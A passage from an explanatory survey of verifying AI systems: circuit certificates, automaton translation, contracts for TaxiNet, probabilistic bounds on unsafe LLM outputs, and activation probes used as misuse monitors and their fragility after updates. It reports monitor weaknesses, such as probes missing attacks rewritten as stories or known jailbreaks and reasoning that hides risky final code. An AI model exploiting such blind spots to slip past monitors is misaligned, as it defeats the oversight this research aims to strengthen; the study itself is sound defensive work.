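If the margin is 0.3 and the differences add up to 20, the radius is 0.3 / 20 = 0.015. A change of 0.01 per entry can reduce the margin by at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, which leaves 0.1, so the choice stays the same. A change of 0.02 could reduce it by 0.4 and reverse the choice. This formula is exact only because Somani removed the final normalisation step. Across the 1,280 prompts, the smallest radius was 0.01515 and the median was 0.0226, so a change of 0.01 per entry cannot reverse the circuit's choice on any of them.

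These changes happen at the very end of the computation and don't correspond to any particular rewording of the prompt. A solver also found that the circuit fails on a short artificial input outside the list. The certificate is exact for the listed prompts but doesn't cover any others.

### Training models to have simple circuits

Gao and colleagues used a different method to get simple circuits, training weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero and each component therefore connects to only a few others. Somani describes the resulting circuits as unusually legible. The one for closing strings has much the same layout as Somani's, with an early MLP block that detects the type of quotation mark and a later attention head that copies it.

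Sparse training simplifies the whole model from the start, so researchers may not have to rebuild each behaviour separately. But they have to train a new model, and its circuits don't directly explain models already in use. Somani's method starts from a densely trained model and keeps most of its performance, but has so far produced one verified circuit at this scale. Somani suggests combining the two, using sparse training to make circuits easier to find and programs to make them easier to verify.

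Circuits that people can read still need checking. Somani took two circuits derived from Gao and colleagues' work, trained a small network to imitate each one, and searched for a short program that explained it. A solver then looked for inputs on which the program and the imitation differed. It found none in the domain for a bracket-counting circuit. The program for a quotes circuit had matched every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-token input (an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark) for which the program output a double mark and the circuit a single one. The program's answer looks sensible, so the program probably described what the circuit should do more accurately than what it actually does.

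### Translating a transformer into an automaton

Instead of certifying a part of a transformer, researchers could translate the whole model into something that computer scientists already know how to analyse. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a weighted automaton, which has a fixed number of states and a matrix of weights for each token. It gives a text w₁ … wₙ the value

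ν M(w₁) M(w₂) … M(wₙ) τ

where ν holds the starting weights, M(w) is the matrix for token w, and τ holds the final weights. For a language model, the value could be the probability of the text. Algorithms already exist for comparing such automata, simplifying them and checking their properties.

The translation rewrites a transformer with a single attention layer as a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. This works because attention computes a weighted average, which requires only two running totals, the sum of the weighted values and the sum of the weights. After a head processes the value 2 with weight 1 and the value 6 with weight 3, the totals are 2 + 18 = 20 and 1 + 3 = 4, and the average is 5. If the next value is 1 with weight 1, the totals become 21 and 5, and the average becomes 4.2.

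The attention weights depend on the attending token, so totals computed for one token can't be reused for the next. The paper's construction handles a single position. To cover a whole text, the memory would need separate totals for every token in the vocabulary. The printed formulas also divide by the total weight twice; leaving out the last division fixes this.

The next step is to build a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible ending. Each cell holds the recurrent network's output for that beginning and ending joined together. If all the rows are combinations of r of them, an automaton with r states can reproduce the network exactly on texts up to the chosen length. Otherwise the automaton only approximates the network. Agarwal and colleagues bound its total error by ε + γ + 2δ, where ε is the recurrent network's own error, γ is the automaton's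 error on short texts, and δ is the probability that a text is longer than the table covers. If ε = 0, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.07.

The table quickly becomes too large to build. For an alphabet of two letters and strings of up to three letters, it has 15 rows and 15 columns. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of up to two tokens, it has about 2.5 billion of each. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tried the method on a real transformer, and they expect any approach based on automata to face a similar trade-off.

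The paper also describes a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow the same distribution as a given automaton. The test needs only samples of text, so in principle a customer could run it through an API, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the texts. The paper overstates what the test can do. It is supposed to accept any model closer to the automaton than a threshold and reject any model further away, but no finite sample can reliably separate two models just on either side of the threshold.

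### Should certificates be the goal?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to work towards proofs of this kind. Those in favour argue that some useful claims, such as "nothing bypasses this safety check", are universal, so no set of successful tests can establish them. They don't expect to prove that a model never produces harmful text, but they argue that narrower proofs can still be useful. Engineers benefit from proofs that certain routines in a web browser never corrupt its memory, even though nobody can prove that the browser never crashes. People also build language models, so they can change a model if a proof is too hard. Somani concludes that at scale "we must build the object we can verify".

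Nanda's pragmatic approach judges methods by their results on safety tasks and gives proofs no special status. A probe that reliably catches harmful requests is valuable even if nobody can prove anything about it. Leo Gao has defended the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He bets that deep understanding will carry over to new models better than methods that merely work on current ones. Gao's aim doesn't depend on formal proof, though a proof could show that a circuit had met it.

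Much of the disagreement is about whether a declared domain can cover the behaviours people worry about. It can cover quote closing, but an engineer who needs matching quotation marks could get them on every prompt by restricting the output with a grammar, without looking inside the model. Deception and harmful advice are hard to define precisely, and they matter most on prompts that nobody has listed. The circuits verified so far also come from models very unlike those in use. Hadad and colleagues worked with at most 72 components, and Somani had to rebuild a model of GPT-2's size to certify one choice between two tokens.

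The experiments give good reasons to distrust partial understanding that rests on a few tests. More than half of the sampled CIFAR-10 circuits failed on inputs very close to the images that had confirmed them. After retraining, the model still contained a program that appeared to explain its answers but had no effect on them. Somani discovered this without a proof, by deleting the program. For current language models, careful experiments like this are probably a better use of most researchers' time than certificates. A solver can still help by searching for counterexamples, since a single input on which an explanation fails is useful even when a proof isn't feasible.

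## What can be guaranteed about a system around an unverified model?

An engineer can sometimes guarantee that a product is safe without proving anything about the model inside it. If a program rejects every ticket summary that contains a card number, staff will never see a card number in a summary, whatever the model writes. In a more complicated system, the engineer can work out which outputs the other components can tolerate, prove that the system is safe if the model produces only those outputs, and then deal with the model separately.

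### Replacing the model with a contract

Assume–guarantee reasoning divides a proof about a system into two parts. Let M₂ be the learned model together with its sensors, M₁ the rest of the system, P the safety property, and A an assumption about how M₂ behaves. The expression ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ means that any system containing M₁ that satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule is

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

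where ∥ means that the two parts run together and "true" stands for no assumption at all. In words, if M₁ is safe whenever A holds, and M₂ always makes A hold, then the whole system is safe. The proof about M₁ uses only A, so an engineer can replace the model without repeating that proof, provided that the new model also satisfies A.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the example of a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. One contract states that the car stops in time whenever the vision network reports a red light. The other states that the network reports a red light whenever the camera shows one. Engineers can prove the first with standard tools, but the second is a claim about every possible image of a traffic light.

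They proposed proving the second contract only for regions of inputs, each built around a cluster of training examples with the same label. On ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks, this gave 177 regions. In 125 of them the network never gives a wrong answer, and in the other 52 the proof rules out only particular wrong answers. Inputs outside the regions have no guarantee, so the system has to recognise them at runtime and switch to a safe fallback. ACAS Xu has five inputs, while a camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, so verified regions would probably cover very few of the images a car encounters.

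### Deriving an assumption for TaxiNet

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by making assumptions only about a network's outputs. It studies TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

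In the simplest version, the plane is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and points left, straight or right, which makes nine combinations. The researchers left the network out of the analysis and let its estimates be arbitrarily wrong, keeping the controller and a model of the plane's motion. A model checker (a program that explores every state a system can reach) first confirmed that the plane stays safe if every estimate is correct. Their software then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find the estimates that lead to them. Forbidding only those estimates gives the weakest assumption, which a network satisfies if and only if the whole system is safe.

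If the plane is on the right and pointing right, it has to turn left immediately. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller do that: the correct one and two harmless errors, "on the right, pointing straight" and "in the centre, pointing right". If the plane is on the right but pointing straight, it can safely turn left or go straight, so six of the nine estimates are acceptable. The network can therefore be wrong, as long as its errors don't make the controller steer unsafely. The project's industrial partner uses rules like these to work out its requirements for the network.

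The method also worked with a finer division into 101 positions instead of three. The network then has 303 possible outputs, and the controller and motion model together have 92,709 states. The software derived an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds.

### Checking the assumption at run time

The second half of the rule requires a proof that the network satisfies the assumption for every image the camera might take. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible, so their monitor checks the assumption while the plane is moving, using only the network's estimates. The plane starts in the centre, pointing straight. If the first estimate makes the controller turn right, the plane ends up on the right, pointing right, and the system then aborts unless the next estimate is one of the three that lead to a left turn. A model checker confirmed that the plane never breaks either safety rule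 while the monitor is running.

This guarantee depends heavily on the model of the plane's motion. The monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the plane can reach, and it computes the current state from the starting point and the commands since then. If wind or a wet surface made the plane move differently than the motion model predicts, the monitor would have the wrong position and could accept a dangerous estimate. A second sensor that measured the plane's position would reduce this risk and let the monitor reject fewer estimates.

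The plane will also abort eventually. Using the network's error rates on 11,108 images, the researchers calculated that the probability of breaking the assumption approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though it rises much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. In one set of measurements, the network located planes in the centre correctly 96% of the time, but planes on the left only 32%. The model of the system doesn't cover what happens after an abort, so an engineer would need a separate argument that the plane can stop safely or hand control to a pilot.

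### Measured error rates in place of the network

A contract can't be used to calculate how likely an accident is if the network sometimes breaks the assumption. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) estimate this by replacing the camera and network with a table of measured probabilities. If the network outputs "centre" for 96 of 100 pictures taken from the centre and "right" for the other four, the table gives "centre" a probability of 0.96 and "right" a probability of 0.04 at that position.

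The controller and the plane's motion turn these estimates into movements. The probability that the plane moves from state s to state s′ in one step is

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y), summed over every estimate y that makes the plane move from s to s′

where α(s, y) is the measured probability of estimate y in state s. TaxiNet identified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so Watson and colleagues made a separate table for each condition. They then calculated the probability that the plane breaks a safety rule during two periods of 20 steps:

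| Lighting in the two periods | Plane probably starts in the centre, pointing straight | Plane probably starts on the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

"Probably" here means with at least 90% probability, and the figures assume the worst starting point for the rest. An engineer who used one table for all images would miss how much the danger depends on the light.

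Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for lighting that nobody can predict. Suppose that, from any permitted mix of starting positions, each period has an error probability of at most ε, and that a plane that gets through the period without an error ends it in a permitted mix again. Then the error probability over k periods, in any order, is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In bright light, from starting positions where ε is 0.01, the limit is 9.6% over ten periods and 63% over 100. For any sequence of bright and dark periods, ε is 0.306 and the limit reaches 84% after five periods.

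The same method gave a simulated model racing car a failure probability of up to 6.9% over four right turns, compared with 33.8% over four left turns. A designer could therefore keep the car on clockwise tracks until it improves. Watson and colleagues caution against taking the percentages too literally, because their models are coarse. The tables also don't account for sampling error. If 200 images of a position contain no instance of a particular mistake, the stand-in assigns that mistake zero probability, although its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Neither table covers lighting that isn't in the data, such as low sun on a wet taxiway.

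### Errors that come in runs

Watson and colleagues assume that the network's estimate depends only on the lighting and the plane's current state, so that once those are fixed, an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next step more likely. This assumption can make a dangerous system look safe.

Suppose a crash happens exactly when the network makes two consecutive errors, and the network is wrong on 1% of images. If the errors are independent, the probability of a crash on a given pair of consecutive images is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But consecutive images show almost the same scene, so whatever caused the first error, perhaps glare or worn paint, will probably still be there. If a second error follows the first with probability 0.9, the probability of a crash is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, which is 90 times larger.

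A test on separate images would find the same 1% error rate in both cases. To tell them apart, engineers would have to measure on video how often one error follows another, and include the previous error in the model's state. Separate tables for bright and dark images remove one shared cause of errors but leave the others. Without knowing how errors are related, an engineer can only say that the probability of two consecutive errors is at most 0.01, since two errors in a row can't be more likely than one. The same is true when a second language model checks the first, because both may misread the same ticket.

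### Bounding a language model's output

A language model's answers are partly random, so one safe answer to a prompt doesn't rule out an unsafe one later. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that bounds the probability of an unsafe answer. The program needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token and a checker, which is any program that reads a finished response and always gives the same verdict on it.

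The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a response whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses and at each step takes the most probable unresolved one. If that response is finished, the checker labels it safe or unsafe. If not, BEAVER runs the model once and adds a branch for every possible next token. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves all the responses above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

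At any point, every possible response is safe, unsafe or still unresolved, so

unsafe mass found ≤ probability of an unsafe response ≤ unsafe mass found + unresolved mass

Suppose the safe responses found so far have a total probability of 0.90 and the unsafe ones 0.02. The remaining 0.08 could be safe or unsafe, so the probability of an unsafe response is between 0.02 and 0.10. These limits are guaranteed rather than estimated, and they hold no matter when the engineer stops the program. To save memory, BEAVER drops some very unlikely branches, but it counts them as unresolved.

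Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks: completing C and C++ code without security flaws, continuing a text without toxic language, and not revealing email addresses from a leaked collection. For each task they used 300 prompts that combined an ordinary request with instructions meant to provoke a violation. They called a prompt risky if the model was certain to have more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule, and safe if the chance was certain to be 10% or less:

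| Model | Code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. The researchers compared BEAVER with a program that samples responses at random and adds up their exact probabilities. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with fewer than a quarter as many runs of the model. On code, it identified only 1.2 times as many.

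That comparison makes sampling look weaker than it is, because the sampling program also had to reach certainty. An engineer who accepts a small chance of error can count violations in a sample. If 10 of 20 sampled responses are toxic, the true rate is almost certainly above 10%. Generating 20 responses of up to 32 tokens each takes at most 640 runs of the model, roughly as many as BEAVER used on the toxicity prompts.

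BEAVER's guarantee would be more valuable for rare failures, but it still leaves too much probability unresolved to show that a failure is rare. For Gemma-3-12B on the toxicity task, the average bounds put the probability of a toxic response between 68% and 97%. To show that fewer than one in a million responses fail, BEAVER would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability, and the number of possible responses grows very quickly with their length. The experiments stopped at 16 or 32 tokens, which is probably shorter than most ticket summaries.

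The guarantee also depends on the checker's accuracy. For toxicity, the checker was another neural network, so the proof concerns what that network classifies as toxic. An exact checker, such as one for card numbers, avoids this problem, but it could also filter the model's outputs directly, which would make BEAVER unnecessary. Wadhwa and colleagues, however, are considering the case where a developer publishes a model's weights and anyone can remove the filter.

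The BEAVER paper also evaluates two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. When code drafted in the reasoning passed the security checker, the final answer was still certified risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other. A person who read only the reasoning would have missed these violations.

### Rare responses

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for rare harmful responses to a single prompt. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, average the model's activations for each group, and treat the difference between the averages as a direction for harmfulness. Their program explores partial responses that are fairly probable and whose activations point in that direction, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The total is a lower bound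 on the probability of a harmful response. The bound holds even if the direction is a poor guide, because each probability comes directly from the model.

On one prompt for Llama 3.2 3B, a search limited to 1,000 tokens proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses and gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 5.2%. The upper limit from sampling is more than 100,000 times the lower limit from the search, so an engineer would know that the model can fail but have little idea how often. About 3,000 harmless responses in a row would reduce the upper limit to 0.12%. The checker looked for words on a list, so it would also have counted a refusal that mentioned one of them as harmful.

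Sampling can easily miss harmful responses that this search finds. In one experiment, the model gave harmful answers after an unlikely opening token that was consistently among its ten most probable choices. A developer could use such examples in further training. But the lower bound can only show that a model is unsafe, because it doesn't include harmful responses that the search missed.

### From one prompt to many

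A product receives many prompts, so an engineer also needs to know how often the model fails across them. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. The programmer represents possible situations as a graph, for example with edges between related questions. The software samples random parts of the graph, turns them into prompts and checks the model's responses. Because the samples are independent, standard statistics give a confidence interval for the failure rate. For driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, gave incorrect or unsafe answers at least 90% of the time.

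Researchers can combine this sampling with BEAVER. In the toxicity experiment, BEAVER labeled 54 of 300 randomly drawn prompts risky for Qwen3-4B, so with 95% confidence it would label between 14% and 23% of prompts in that distribution risky. The true share could be higher, because undecided prompts count as not risky. On the email task, at least 42% of the prompts were risky for every model.

These methods make different claims:

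| Result | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| BEAVER's bounds | Every response to one prompt, up to a length limit | Other prompts, longer responses, and settings that change how software picks tokens |
| Nazeri and colleagues' lower bound | The harmful responses found for one prompt | Harmful responses that the search missed |
| Their upper limit from sampling | The failure rate on one prompt, with 95% confidence | Other prompts |
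| Chaudhary and colleagues' intervals | The average failure rate over a distribution of prompts, at a stated confidence | Prompts from elsewhere, including those of an attacker who searches for failures |

Only BEAVER and the lower bound need the model's token probabilities. A customer who uses a model through an API could still estimate a failure rate by sampling.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes extending proofs about whole systems to AI in general, including highly autonomous systems. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right. In the TaxiNet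 study, the world model was the model of the plane's motion, the specification was the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees, and the verifier was the model checker.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two components accurately enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, software would struggle to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimates that some proposals about biology would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, considers the limits on specifying correct behaviour fundamental, partly because even simple forms of self-verification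 are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone wouldn't rule out the proposal, since neural network verification is also NP-complete and often still succeeds.

Supporters reply that the proposal doesn't promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can contain probabilities, so a proof might put an upper limit on the chance of harm instead of ruling harm out. This makes the goal more realistic, but any probability still comes from the world model. In the example of two consecutive errors, a wrong assumption about how errors are related made the calculated risk 90 times too low.

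A world model also doesn't have to be exact, because an over-approximation is enough for a sound proof. But it is hard to keep the over-approximation tight enough to prove anything useful. Suppose the motion model for the taxiing plane allowed up to 0.2 metres of sideways drift at each step. After 40 steps, a monitor that calculated the position only from the commands would have to allow for 8 metres of drift, and could no longer guarantee that the plane was on the taxiway. A position sensor could prevent this build-up.

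People are much harder to over-approximate. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, presents it as a way to handle AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they can exploit human psychology. A commenter responds by asking how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that a system must not exploit it. The TaxiNet and BEAVER work doesn't suggest an answer.

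Another comment calls the idea of useful over-approximations "risible" and argues that run-time monitoring would be pointless if a guarantee existed. The second objection is weak because the monitor in the TaxiNet system makes the guarantee possible by stopping the plane when the network breaks the assumption. A monitor could similarly watch for signs that the world model is wrong.

In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provably safe systems argues that engineers should design systems so that people can verify their safety, instead of trying to verify existing ones. Somani reached much the same conclusion about circuits. Designing for verification is most practical where engineers control the surroundings as well as the system, and software is probably the best example. In software, the world model can be the exact rules of a programming language.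 A language model could write a program and a proof that it meets its specification, and a small, trusted checker could confirm the proof without anyone having to trust the model. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety. He also expects that developers who built only such tools couldn't compete with those building generally capable AI.

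## Can engineers build on internal signals that last?

The monitor on the taxiing plane checked only the network's outputs. A company that runs its own language model can also monitor and change the model's activations. The team that handles support tickets might want a number that shows whether a ticket contains a deadline, and a control that makes summaries mention deadlines more often. Other programs could then use both without anyone studying the network again. But further training and different server settings change a model's activations, so a signal taken from them can be part of an interface only if it keeps its meaning through such changes.

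### Probes and steering

The simplest reading is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of an activation h by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold τ:

score = w · h + b, and the probe flags the input if score > τ

Training sets the weights w and the offset b from labelled examples, such as tickets with and without deadlines. If w = (2, −1), b = 0 and τ = 1, the activation (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the probe flags it.

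The simplest control is steering, which adds a vector v to an activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Researchers often use the difference between two average activations as v, as Nazeri and colleagues did to find their direction for harmfulness. If the averages are (3, 1) for tickets with deadlines and (1, 1) for those without, then v = (2, 0). Adding half of v changes the activation (1.5, 0.5) to (2.5, 0.5) and raises the probe's score from 2.5 to 4.5. That rise is plain arithmetic, and it would happen even if the later layers ignored the change. To find out whether steering works, an engineer has to look at the summaries.

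Software for reading and changing activations is easy to get for open-weight models. Libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight let a program select an activation by its layer and token position, then record or overwrite it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service, runs such programs on models that it hosts. Commercial APIs mostly return only text, so usually only the provider can attach a probe to a commercial model. The libraries standardise only the address of an activation, so "layer 12, last token" still exists after a model update, but the values there may represent something different.

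### Probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind already uses probes in Gemini products to catch misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe how they developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main attraction of probes is their low cost. Because Gemini computes the activations anyway, running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each prompt.

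An ordinary linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, which works badly on long prompts. Suppose the threshold is 0, harmless tokens score −1, and an attack consists of 20 tokens that score 5 each. If the prompt also contains 20 harmless tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags the attack. If the same attack is in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (100 − 9,980) / 10,000, or about −0.99, and the probe misses it.

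A probe can instead use the highest score it finds anywhere in the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had proposed taking the highest value of a running average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. They trained it on short prompts and conversations, then tested it on prompts that often contained hundreds of thousands of tokens of code:

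| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed with known jailbreaks | Attacks missed when rewritten as stories | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

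The running average caught most attacks but flagged too many harmless prompts, because a long prompt has many chances to produce a high score by accident. It also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The selected probe avoided most of these false alarms but still missed over 40% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. These results come from test sets, not the deployed system.

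The researchers combined each classifier's error rates into one weighted score, where lower is better. The selected probe scored 2.64% and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%. The researchers say they gave missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, but the published scores fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the same error rates would give about 4.2% for the probe and 3.1% for Flash, so the probe is further behind Flash than the published scores suggest.

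Combining a probe with a language model may be the best option. In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to the language model. When Flash checked about 8% of the prompts, the combined error was lower than for either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues also got good results by training a probe directly on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive. A team that has to replace its probes after each update would face that expense every time.

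### What further training does to a probe

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how often updates break a probe. Duan trained linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and to tell whether a request that looks unsafe really is. Duan then changed the models in up to twelve ways, kept the probes the same, and measured AUROC, which is how often a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one (0.5 is guessing).

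Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, did little harm. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the comparisons and never ended below 0.70. Fine-tuning did much more harm. After LoRA, which saves compute by training only small additional matrices, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the comparisons, or 54% when the model was quantized before fine-tuning. About one probe in seven ended below 0.70 after fine-tuning. The 2,520 comparisons came from only two models and reused the same data across layers, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

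Some probes were also much less stable than others. Drops of at least 0.05 occurred in 57% of comparisons for the personal information probe but only 8% for the probe that separates unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes. That probe stayed fairly stable even when the fine-tuning was meant to change how the model refuses requests. An engineer therefore can't assume that only training on the same subject puts a probe at risk. Duan could use the probes' accuracy and the layout of the original activations to predict which ones were likely to fail, but recommends using these predictions only to decide which probes to test first.

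Most of the information was still in the activations, since new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. An engineer runs the old and new models on the same texts, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old coordinates, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it by a lenient standard, which required regaining only half of the lost AUROC, but typical results were better than that. The personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

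Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, may cause losses that are harder to repair. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used prompts that pair words, as in "lock: balance", followed by unrelated words and the question "The task for lock is:". A probe predicted the paired word from the model's activations, and its score was the share of prompts it got right. While a 7-billion-parameter model was being trained on coding problems, the score of a probe fitted before that training fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint still fell to 0.792.

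Refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The rest could mean that the model stored less information about the pairs, or stored it in a form that a linear probe reads less well. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't claim to distinguish these explanations. Elsewhere, they report no detectable trend for a refitted probe on the same series of checkpoints, so the fall to 0.792 is less certain than the decay of the frozen probe.

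A more complex probe might last longer. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, so that developers could track its progress without waiting for full answers. On one checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, a linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.58, while a small transformer that read many of the model's layers reached 0.79. Liu and colleagues report that probes trained on earlier checkpoints still made useful predictions on later ones, and that using probes cut an evaluation from about an hour to three minutes. This is only indirect evidence about safety monitors, because predicting success on a benchmark is a different task from spotting an attack.

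### Rounding errors

A probe can also give a different result even when the model hasn't changed. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

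*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often a probe classifies the same input differently when the batch size or number format changes. The experiment used 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not.

Verdicts changed 0.076% of the time for probes that read the end of the prompt and 2.76% of the time for probes that read the 20th token of the model's answer. Most of this increase came from differences in the text. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size altered the first token of 2.1% of answers, and by the 20th token a quarter of the pairs of runs had different tokens. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the two runs had produced different text, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched.

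Average accuracy hid most of these changes, just as it hides losses between versions of a model. At the 20th token, accuracy typically differed by only 0.31 points between runs, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts, so an auditor who needs repeatable results could rerun the model in that format.

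These were fairly easy classification tasks. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they have to separate harder cases while raising very few false alarms. The batches also had at most 16 inputs, and busy servers may behave differently. Khatri found a more serious failure when running Gemma 3 4B in float16, another 16-bit format. Some activations exceeded the largest number the format can store, and every deeper layer in the test then produced invalid values. An engineer can at least detect this failure automatically and switch the probe off.

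### Measuring activations against anchors

Probes depend on the coordinates a model happens to use. Suppose an update rotates the activation space by 90 degrees, so that the activation (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). A fixed probe with weights (1, 0) now reads 0 instead of 1. If the update also rotates the later layers to match, the model behaves exactly as before, but the probe no longer works.

An engineer can avoid this by comparing activations with one another. For example, if an anchor, which is a fixed example text, also had the activation (1, 0), the update rotates that activation to (0, 1) too, so its cosine similarity to the first activation is still 1. A relative representation describes each activation only by its similarity to a list of such anchors, so the rotation does not affect a probe trained on these similarities.

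Other changes do affect a relative representation. The activation (1, 1) is 45 degrees from the anchor (1, 0), but if an update triples the second coordinate, the angle grows to about 72 degrees. Relative representations therefore help only to the extent that training preserves the angles between examples.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that enough of this structure is shared to move probes between separately trained models. Their method has four steps:

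1. Join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector, so that nobody has to decide which layers correspond in two models.
2. Measure the angle between this vector and the vector for each anchor. With 300 anchors, every model's state becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's size.
3. Train a linear probe on these lists, using labelled examples from one model.
4. Run a second model on the same anchors, which need no labels, and apply the probe to its angles unchanged.

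In a test on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 94.8 out of a possible 100 when applied to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe trained directly on the larger model reached 96.0. The similarity of the models' activation vectors can't explain such transfers by itself. Ordinary probes did no better than chance when the researchers moved them between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose activations have the same number of entries.

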